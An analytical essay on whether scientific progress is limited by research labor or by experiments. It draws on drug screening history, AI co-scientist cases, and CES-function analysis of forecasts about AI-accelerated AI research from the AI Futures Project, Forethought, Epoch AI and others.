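Capable, a San Francisco startup, says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, by the biologist Blekhman, reports that Capable built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. Blekhman attributes the gain in speed to this reorganization and none of it to AI. That seems too strong, because a one-day test would not produce a one-day cycle if chemists still needed months to design each drug.

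Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) warns that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive and are still at an early stage. Cells also need time to grow, even when robots handle them. This sets a minimum length for each experimental cycle but does not limit how many experiments a laboratory can run in parallel.

### Drug discovery and the validity of tests

Drug companies automated much of their early research decades ago. Jack Scannell, an industry analyst, and colleagues collected the figures in 2012. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Testing a collection of compounds against a protein became about ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. Yet new drug approvals per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall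 of about 80-fold. Scannell and colleagues called this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backward, after Moore's law).

Scannell and colleagues gave several reasons for the decline in drug approvals per dollar. Regulators had become more cautious, new drugs had to improve on a growing stock of good old ones, and companies had hired and spent too freely. Any of these could lower approvals per dollar even if the science was going well. The decline also stopped around 2010, and a 2020 follow-up that Scannell co-wrote found a modest recovery. Still, if the supply of compounds and tests had been the main limit before 2010, such large increases in both should have shown up somewhere in the results.

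In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley argued that the quality of the tests had mattered more than their number. A test has high predictive validity if the compounds that do well in it also do well in patients. Their argument can be put in a simple form. Suppose a compound's score in the laboratory and its value to patients both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. A company tests N compounds and picks the one with the best score. Its expected value to patients, in standard deviations above the average compound, is

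r × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected highest score among N compounds.

| Compounds tested | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

Testing a million compounds with a validity (correlation) of 0.4 gives no better result than testing a thousand with a validity of 0.6. Raising validity by 1 percent raises the expected value by 1 percent, while running 1 percent more tests raises it by less than 0.1 percent. Both factors limit the result independently, but validity has a much larger effect. If the tests become slightly less valid as companies automate them, output can fall even while throughput rises sharply.

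The weakness of this argument is that r is hard to measure. Few compounds reach patients, so a company can count its tests far more easily than it can find out how well they predict results in patients. That may also explain why companies invested so heavily in running more tests.

Drugs against HIV show how good validity can speed up drug development. As Hill and Stein recount, experiments early in the AIDS epidemic established that the virus could not multiply without a certain enzyme. Biologists reported the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to block it, and regulators approved the first such drug in 1995. The process took about six years instead of the usual 10 to 15, partly because regulators hurried and partly because stopping the virus in a dish is a good sign that a drug will stop it in a patient. Mouse models of Alzheimer's disease have been a much poorer guide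 to what will work in patients.

Whether validity is a third limit, besides labor and throughput, depends on what throughput means. If throughput means the number of informative experiments, better validity is one way to raise it, because a test that predicts nothing doesn't count. If throughput means tests per day, which is what companies usually report, validity is a separate limit. Inference Magazine expects experimental throughput to be the most likely bottleneck in biomedical research. A funder who takes that to mean tests per day could buy robots when the field needs better tests.

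The remedies are different too. A laboratory can buy capacity, but to improve a test it needs people who understand the disease, and it needs patient results to compare the test with, which arrive slowly. Cheap sequencing has helped by giving companies better reasons for choosing what to screen against, although it did not make screening faster. In 2024 the geneticist Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs whose targets had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to get from first human trials to approval as those without it.

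Laboratories also sometimes accept lower validity to get higher throughput. One of Blekhman's readers noticed an example involving Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that identified a possible treatment for a common form of blindness. Robin proposed a test on retinal cells taken directly from tissue, together with parts of the eye's light-sensing cells. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line and beads, which were quicker and easier to get. If such a change let a laboratory test 10,000 compounds instead of 1,000 but lowered r from 0.6 to 0.5, the table shows that the gain and the loss would cancel out.

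### Validation or institutions?

Google DeepMind and Blekhman both think that making ideas easier to produce will not by itself speed up most of science, but they identify different obstacles. Google DeepMind interviewed ten of its own researchers and engineers and concluded that the new bottleneck is validation, or finding out whether an idea is true. Its AI agents can produce many hypotheses and candidate solutions, but testing them remains slow and costly.

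José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. They had not yet published the answer when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, one of DeepMind's agents. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, with the team's own ranked first. DeepMind says the idea would have saved the team years if they had had it at the start. They would still have had to prove it, though, so it would not have saved them all of that time.

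Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs worked in tests on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are far too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. But if it does, a shortage of experiments would make the research labor of choosing which drugs to test more valuable.

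DeepMind recommends building automated laboratories and opening public facilities to scientists who need to test predictions. It has an interest in this view, since it promotes the idea that its agents have made hypotheses abundant. But its interviews also show that validation takes more than equipment. One of the leaders of Co-Scientist warned that a single invented claim deep in a long report can make the whole report worthless, and finding that claim may take an expert. Even in mathematics, where computers can check many proofs, another researcher expects AI to produce results faster than people can review them.

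Blekhman argues that biomedical projects face delays that neither more scientists nor more instruments would remove. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and the application may fail. Ethics boards, biosafety committees and university lawyers add months. Researchers have to wait for mice to breed and sometimes to grow old. Journals struggle to find reviewers. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. Blekhman concludes that funders, universities and journals would do more for science by speeding up their own procedures.

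The 5 percent figure is illustrative and low, because Blekhman also lists data analysis and editing among the tasks AI can do. If these tasks together took 30 percent of a project's time, doing them instantly would make the project about 1.4 times as fast. Blekhman's account also omits the possibility that better hypotheses reduce the number of experiments.

A long delay does not always limit output, either. If a funder decided on a grant in one month instead of 15, a young scientist with a single project would finish 14 months earlier, but a large laboratory with other projects would produce about as much as before. Blekhman's list is therefore a better guide to how soon a particular discovery will arrive than to how many discoveries a field makes each year. Committees that reject or restrict projects, however, do change that number.

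The reader who noticed Robin's substituted cells also proposed a way to test the value of AI's choices. As hypotheses multiply, laboratories will test a smaller fraction of them, so the ranking will matter more. A laboratory could include two or three low-ranked candidates in every screen and compare their success rate with that of the top-ranked ones. If the rates are similar, the ranking saves no experiments, and extra AI labor only adds to the hypotheses waiting to be tested. This test would add little work and would address the main uncertainty in both accounts.

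### What the cases have in common, and how they mislead

| Case | What grew | What happened to the final output | What limited it next | How long the shift took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | Genomes per dollar, 190,000-fold | About half of patients with suspected single-gene disorders still undiagnosed | Experts' time and knowledge of what variants do | 10 to 15 years |
| Protein structure | Available structures, more than 1,000-fold | Modest shift of basic research toward new proteins, none visible in drug tests | Experiments on function and disease | Less than three years |
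| A-Lab | Automated synthesis, to about 21 recipes a day | Disputed | Expert checking of the products | Weeks |
| Drug screening | Molecules per chemist, perhaps 800-fold | Approvals per dollar fell until about 2010 | Probably the validity of tests, along with trials and regulation | Decades |

Labor and experiments limit output together most clearly in the diagnosis of rare diseases, where more experts would shorten the wait and more experiments would explain more variants. Both also clearly limit short cycles like Capable's. Labor is the main limit in the insect survey and, after automation, at the A-Lab. Experiments on living things seem to be the main limit in the work that follows AlphaFold, though people also have to design and interpret them. In drug screening, neither the number of chemists nor the number of tests seems to have been the main problem.

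Several of the cases resemble serial limitation in ecology, where relieving one shortage exposes another. This pattern is partly a result of choosing famous cases, which became famous because one input grew by a factor of hundreds or thousands. A change that large makes almost any input plentiful. In the CES function with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a thousandfold increase in one input lowers the elasticity of output with respect to that input from 0.5 to 0.06, while a twofold increase lowers it only to 0.43. An ordinary laboratory, whose staff and equipment change by a few percent a year, could have two substantial limits for decades and never be the subject of a case study.

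The best-known cases also tend to involve problems that suit AI. Structural biologists had a precise question, decades of experimental results to train models on and a regular contest for scoring predictions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can unlock progress when a bottleneck is clearly defined and data already exist. Many fields have neither, so AlphaFold probably makes bottlenecks in other fields look easier to remove with AI than they are, even though its downstream effects have so far been modest.

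## What forecasts of AI-accelerated research assume, and how the answer changes them

Suppose that AI gives a company ten times as much research labor while its capacity for experiments stays the same. The effect depends heavily on the starting balance, meaning the weight that experiments have in the production function today. With the CES function and ρ = −0.4, research speeds up by these factors:

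| Weight on experiments | Ten times the labor | A thousand times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 103 | 316 |

Two forecasters could agree completely about how well labor replaces experiments and still disagree about whether research will become 1.2 or 7 times as fast. If we instead hold the weight at 50 percent and vary ρ, the results start out much closer together:

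| ρ | Ten times the labor | A thousand times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.155 | 2.9 | 13 | 88 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | none |

At ten times the labor, going from ρ = −1 to Cobb–Douglas raises the speed-up only from 1.8 to 3.2. At a thousand times, it raises it from 2 to 32. A forecast for the next year or two therefore needs a good estimate of the starting weight, while σ matters most for what happens after AI has taken over nearly all research labor. (Fixed proportions are an exception, since extra labor achieves nothing at any scale if the inputs are evenly matched.)

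Estimates of the weight vary a lot even for one company. OpenAI's spending in 2024 implied a weight between 0.59 and 0.91, depending on what counts as an experiment and as pay. With ρ = −0.4, ten times the labor would make its research 2.0 times as fast if the weight is 0.59, but 1.15 times as fast if it is 0.91.

### Coders, chips and taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when a leading company will have an automated coder, which could replace all its programmers, and a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all its researchers too. It calculates progress in five steps:

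1. Coding consists of many tasks. As AI systems become more capable, they can do more of the tasks and do them more efficiently. The tasks combine in a CES function with ρ = −2, so the ones that AI does badly hold back the others.
2. Coders who work in parallel bring diminishing returns. By default, four times the coding labor counts as only twice as much.
3. Coding labor and experiment compute combine in a second CES function, with a median ρ of −0.155 (σ = 0.87). Compute has diminishing returns too. The model calls the result experiment throughput, a term that here covers writing the code for experiments as well as running them.
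4. Research taste multiplies throughput, because better-chosen experiments teach more. The product is research effort.
5. Research effort makes AI software more efficient, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better software and more training compute make AI systems more capable, and the cycle starts again.

If L is coding labor and C is experiment compute, both relative to today, the third and fourth steps are

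research effort = taste × [αC^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α)L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ).

The modelers had no data from which to estimate α and ρ directly, so they guessed at hypothetical cases, such as how much progress would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute and how fast it would be with unlimited coding labor. Their 90 percent interval for the pace of progress with unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times normal. The AI Futures Project states that many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses.

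With ρ at −0.155, a limit of 2 implies a weight on compute of 0.90, and a limit of 201 implies 0.44. With equal weights, the same two limits would imply a σ of 0.5 and 0.88. The modelers therefore can't separate the starting balance from substitution using only a guess about unlimited labor, so they also need the guess about having less compute.

The geometric midpoint of the range is a limit of 20, which implies a weight of 0.63. With that weight, ten times the coding labor makes research 1.5 times as fast, and a hundred times makes it 2.1 times as fast. At the start, one percent more compute raises research effort by about 0.4 percent and one percent more coding labor raises it by about 0.2 percent, so the model assumes independent co-limitation from the beginning.

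Taste, by contrast, multiplies everything else, so a shortage of compute doesn't reduce its effect. The original settings gave the median researcher a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand a taste of 3.7. The model uses the average taste of the company's researchers, so replacing them all with AI with a taste of 3.7 would raise research effort about 3.4-fold without more chips. That is probably an overestimate, because real companies already let their best researchers choose the largest experiments. The model also ties an AI system's taste to its general capability. If AI systems instead learn taste mainly by seeing how experiments turn out, as people do, a shortage of experiments would hold back taste as well.

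In this model, whether AI research can keep accelerating without more compute depends mostly on taste. If only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before, in the median case with the December settings. In 38 percent of the simulations, each doubling would take less time than the one before.

According to the same post, the group's earlier model counted only labor as an input to software progress. Adding experiment compute delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about a year, out of a total delay of about five years. Correcting the effects of early automation, including diminishing returns to research, added about two years.

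Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, shortened the predicted time between automated coding and superintelligence partly because the model leaves out a way around the compute shortage. A company with vast amounts of labor could switch to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments. The laboratory choosing between projects A and B made the same adjustment.

### What the November 2026 update changed

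The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) began to base the date mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It also accounted for the time it takes to retrain a model before a software improvement has any effect, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely.

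The largest change came in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development substantially. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

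Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by keeping the model and its parameter ranges, including how labor and compute combine, and selecting the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates. Simpler extrapolations, such as extending the recent trend in research taste, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

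We can infer something about the starting balance between labor and experiments from a speed-up of 1.7. With ρ = −0.4 and experiments held fixed, reaching that speed-up takes 1.8 times the labor if experiments have a weight of 10 percent, 3.3 times at 50 percent, and 13 times at 70 percent. At 90 percent, no amount of labor would be enough, because the speed-up cannot exceed 1.3. So if AI labor alone produced the acceleration, experiments were not close to being the only limit. This inference is much weaker if Anthropic added research compute as its labor grew, as Tadepalli argued.

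The simple extrapolations extend a trend from a period when Anthropic may have been relieving a shortage of compute, so they implicitly assume that Anthropic can keep doing so. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns so far, but we would not expect to see them yet, because an average speed-up of 1.7 is well below most of the ceilings under discussion.

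### Forecasts with a fixed stock of compute

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts at the point where AI can do all AI research. Research compute then stays fixed, and better software provides more AI labor. Labor and compute combine in a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights:

research input = L^0.5 × C^0.5.

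As in Forethought's interviews, 30 copies that think 30 times as fast replace each human researcher. Davidson and Houlden treat the faster thinking as a full 30-fold gain. They discount the extra copies for duplicated work, so 30 copies count as 30^0.6, or about 7.7. Effective labor thus rises 231-fold, and software progress becomes about 15 times as fast (231^0.5). The table shows what the same increase in labor would do under other assumptions:

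| Weight on experiments | ρ = 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | ρ = −0.155 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 15 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 134 | 103 | 54 |

Davidson and Houlden compared this formula with surveys of researchers and settled on a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. In a Cobb–Douglas function, that range corresponds to an output elasticity of labor between 0.13 and 0.64, so it covers quite a lot of disagreement about the starting balance.

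One of the surveys they cite implies a much lower weight on experiments than OpenAI's accounts do. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected to progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. With ρ = −0.4, this implies a weight of only 0.15 and a ceiling of about 115. A weight of 0.59, the lowest value from the accounts, would imply an 80 percent slowdown. The difference may arise because companies overspend on research compute, or because the researchers imagined switching to cheaper experiments while the rest of the company kept running the large ones. In the second case, their answer is weak evidence about a shortage that affects everyone.

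After the initial speed-up, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labor doubles. Davidson and Houlden began with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because researchers would no longer get a growing supply of experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer discover algorithms that work only on larger hardware. A final cut, to account for ideas getting harder to find, left a median of 1.2.

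In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, software alone has about a 60 percent chance of producing at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of producing at least ten. A year of progress here means the total progress made in a year at recent rates. They credit software with half of that, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress. They put little faith in the exact numbers.

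Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, who proposed giving research teams random compute budgets, were more pessimistic about fixed compute. They estimated r from the growth of OpenAI's inputs and of software efficiency:

r = g_A / [εg_K + (1 − ε)g_L].

g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of software efficiency, compute and staff, and ε is the output elasticity of compute. They used continuous growth rates of 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85, which correspond to multiplying by 3.0, 3.7 and 2.3 each year. They set ε at about two-thirds, based on compute's share of spending. These values give an r of 0.96 when both compute and staff grow, and a third of that, about 0.32, when only staff grows. Their other estimates, which used counts of research papers, had central values above 1, but dividing those by three also put them below 1.

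The conclusion again depends on the starting balance, ε. If ε is 0.5, the return with fixed compute would be 0.51. If it is 0.15, as the interviewed researchers' answer implies, the return would be 1.02, just enough for progress to keep accelerating. Ho and Whitfill also point out that if labor and compute are both essential to sustained growth, the fixed supply of compute must eventually limit what growing labor can achieve, whatever r is.

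The two forecasts disagree less about the effect of fixed compute than their conclusions suggest. Fixed compute lowers Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r by a factor of about 2.4, from 4 to 1.7, and Ho and Whitfill's by a factor of 3. Much of the remaining difference comes from how much weight Davidson and Houlden give to AI systems becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

Davidson (2026) later reconsidered the effect of algorithms that need larger hardware, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In a hypothetical example, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. With fixed compute, nobody would get the fourfold gain. Davidson thinks this changes forecasts little if companies measure their progress every few months, because training runs grow little in that time.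 Estimates from data that span many years would need a larger correction.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what condition AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and compute. They multiply three responses, and the product has to be above 1:

(software progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1.

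Each response is an elasticity. They set the first to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The starting balance doesn't affect that number because, according to their sources, staff and chips both grew about threefold. For the third, a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, when training becomes 2.7 times as efficient.

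The second response therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point has actually raised productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, each point multiplied their productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09.

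The fourfold gain that staff reported is probably an overestimate, and it measures only the productivity of people, while research effort also includes experiments. If labor's elasticity is 0.4, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort only 1.7-fold, or an average of about 3.5 percent per point over 16 points. But the recent gain per point may be much larger than that average. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

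They also calculate the response in a second way that depends more directly on the balance of inputs. In this version, the response equals γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers and γ measures the extent to which better AI makes up for running fewer copies. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, AI researchers would have to account for half of all research spending for the response to reach 0.15. If experiments took 59 percent of spending, AI researchers could have at most 41 percent, and the response would be at most about 0.12. This calculation uses old data for γ and assumes that companies spend sensibly, but it shows how a large weight on experiments can keep the loop below the threshold.

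The condition could be met at first and later fail, because labor's elasticity falls as experiments grow scarce relative to labor. Each further gain in AI capability then adds less research effort. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a tenfold increase in labor reduces the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.28.

The paper describes a similar effect within software. If training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the gain to a factor of two. Progress would speed up and then stall, which the paper calls a growth spurt.

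### Limits on working in parallel

More researchers and chips may not help if they can't all be used at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds this limit to the usual growth models. In the resulting model, effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that manages teams of AI agents is one example of this technology.

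Some steps also have to wait for others. When each experiment builds on the last, more chips let a company run more projects at once, but no single project finishes sooner. Faster chips would help, and so would methods that need fewer experiments in sequence.

Most forecasts handle this only through diminishing returns. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, a million times as many copies of the same speed would make progress 63 times as fast, and adding more copies would always help. Trammell objects that at any given moment there is a largest number of researchers that a company can use productively. What follows depends on how fast that number grows:

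- If it grows at least as fast as effective research inputs, the usual forecasts still hold.
- If it grows more slowly than inputs but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

Trammell has no estimate of which case applies. Historically, the supply of researchers and equipment was probably the more important limit. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project roughly allowed for unknown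 delays of this kind. In a quarter of Halstead's simulations, the time between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts had to be at least six months.

The coincidence argument applies best to Trammell's model, because in it one limit takes over abruptly from the other. Research inputs and parallelization technology limit progress together only if they match exactly. But a company with more AI researchers than it can coordinate has a strong reason to work on coordination, so it may keep the two nearly matched.

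### How the models treat the starting balance

| Forecast | Starting balance | If labor grows and experiments don't |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Guesses about less compute and unlimited coders | Coding reaches a ceiling, but taste can keep improving |
| Forethought | Equal weights, checked against surveys | Progress keeps rising with labor, and may accelerate |
| Ho and Whitfill | Two-thirds on compute, from spending | Labor still helps, but with a third of the returns |
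| Cunningham and colleagues | Shares of spending, mostly unknown | Labor's elasticity may fall and end the acceleration |
| Trammell | Research inputs treated as one quantity | Not modeled separately, but coordination and waiting set a limit |

None of these forecasts tests whether both inputs limit research today. The first four build in some weight on each, and most of the evidence for the weights consists of spending shares and researchers' guesses. To see how much the answer matters, suppose that labor rises tenfold, and then that experiments increase as well:

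| What limits research today | Ten times the labor | The same, with twice the experiments | The same, with ten times the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor only (fixed proportions, 50% more experimental capacity than needed) | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Experiments only (fixed proportions) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Both, simultaneously (fixed proportions) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Both, independently (ρ = −0.4, equal weights) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 10 |

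A company whose research is limited only by labor, but which has little spare capacity for experiments, gains less from ten times the labor than a company limited by both labor and experiments. Showing that labor is the bottleneck today is therefore not enough to justify a forecast of rapid acceleration, because the forecast also depends on how soon the next limit would bind.

The second and third rows are identical. If neither input can replace the other, a forecast of abundant AI labor is the same whether experiments are the only limit or labor matches them exactly. An exact match, which Greenblatt found very unlikely, would matter only if a company gained experiments without gaining labor.

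### Buying compute and designing better experiments

A company can respond to a shortage of experiments by buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this as an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI brings in more revenue to pay for more compute. They expect such loops to be slower than the software loop, though revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year. Investors can also fund compute before the revenue arrives. Construction is harder to speed up, and local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

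With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a company whose labor grew tenfold through AI would do research 2.4 times as fast if its number of experiments stayed the same. If its experiments instead grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips (about 3.3-fold a year), research would be 5.4 times as fast after a year. But if only near-frontier experiments count, and the largest training run grows 4.5-fold in the same year, the company could run about a quarter fewer experiments than before. Research would then be only 2.0 times as fast, unless the company aimed for a smaller training run, as Greenblatt suggested. The disputed choice of how to count experiments therefore affects the forecast more than a moderate change in σ would.

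Better experiments relieve the shortage without any construction. The third column of the table shows the effect of doubling what researchers learn from each experiment. Some evidence suggests that AI research taste is improving quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Those results led Lifland to assume faster progress in taste. AI has done worse on open-ended research, which is a harder test.

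### Forecasts for laboratory science

Forecasts of AI research can't be applied to laboratory science just by treating equipment as the equivalent of compute. A company with working code for an experiment can run it again on any free chip, but a biologist who wants to repeat an experiment a thousand times needs a thousand sets of cells or animals, somewhere to keep them and someone to handle them.

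AI research and laboratory research differ partly in how fast their supply of experiments can grow. If the number of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, there will be 36 times as many in three years. Measured research capital in the United States has grown by 3.4 percent a year, or about 11 percent in three years. Suppose both fields get a thousand times the labor in that time, with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights. AI research would be 113 times as fast if every chip adds experiments in proportion, while laboratory research would be 5.3 times as fast. But if only near-frontier experiments count and training runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, faster than the number of chips, AI research would be only 2.0 times as fast, a smaller gain than in laboratory research.

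The starting weight is also easy to get wrong. Labor accounts for around 70 percent of American R&D spending, which would leave a weight of 30 percent on everything else and give a ceiling of 20. But that labor includes feeding mice, preparing samples and running instruments, which AI can't do without robots. If half of the labor is work like this, the weight on inputs that AI doesn't supply rises to 65 percent, and the ceiling falls to 2.9. The even split is only an illustration, but any forecaster who uses national R&D figures has to divide labor in some similar way.

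More equipment can't shorten the time laboratories spend waiting for living things. If a treatment needs four six-month animal studies, one after another, the studies take two years however many laboratories work on them. Extra laboratories could test more treatments at the same time, but the returns would diminish quickly, as in drug screening. Trammell's limit on parallel work may therefore bind much sooner in biology than in AI research.

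Trammell uses a robot factory to show how technology can loosen this limit. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Simulators could do the same in parts of laboratory science, and Cunningham and colleagues mention computational chemistry as a field where fast progress in AI might bring breakthroughs while messier fields lag behind. But scientists can trust a simulator only as far as they have checked it against real experiments, so the fields that most need one often have the least data to build it.
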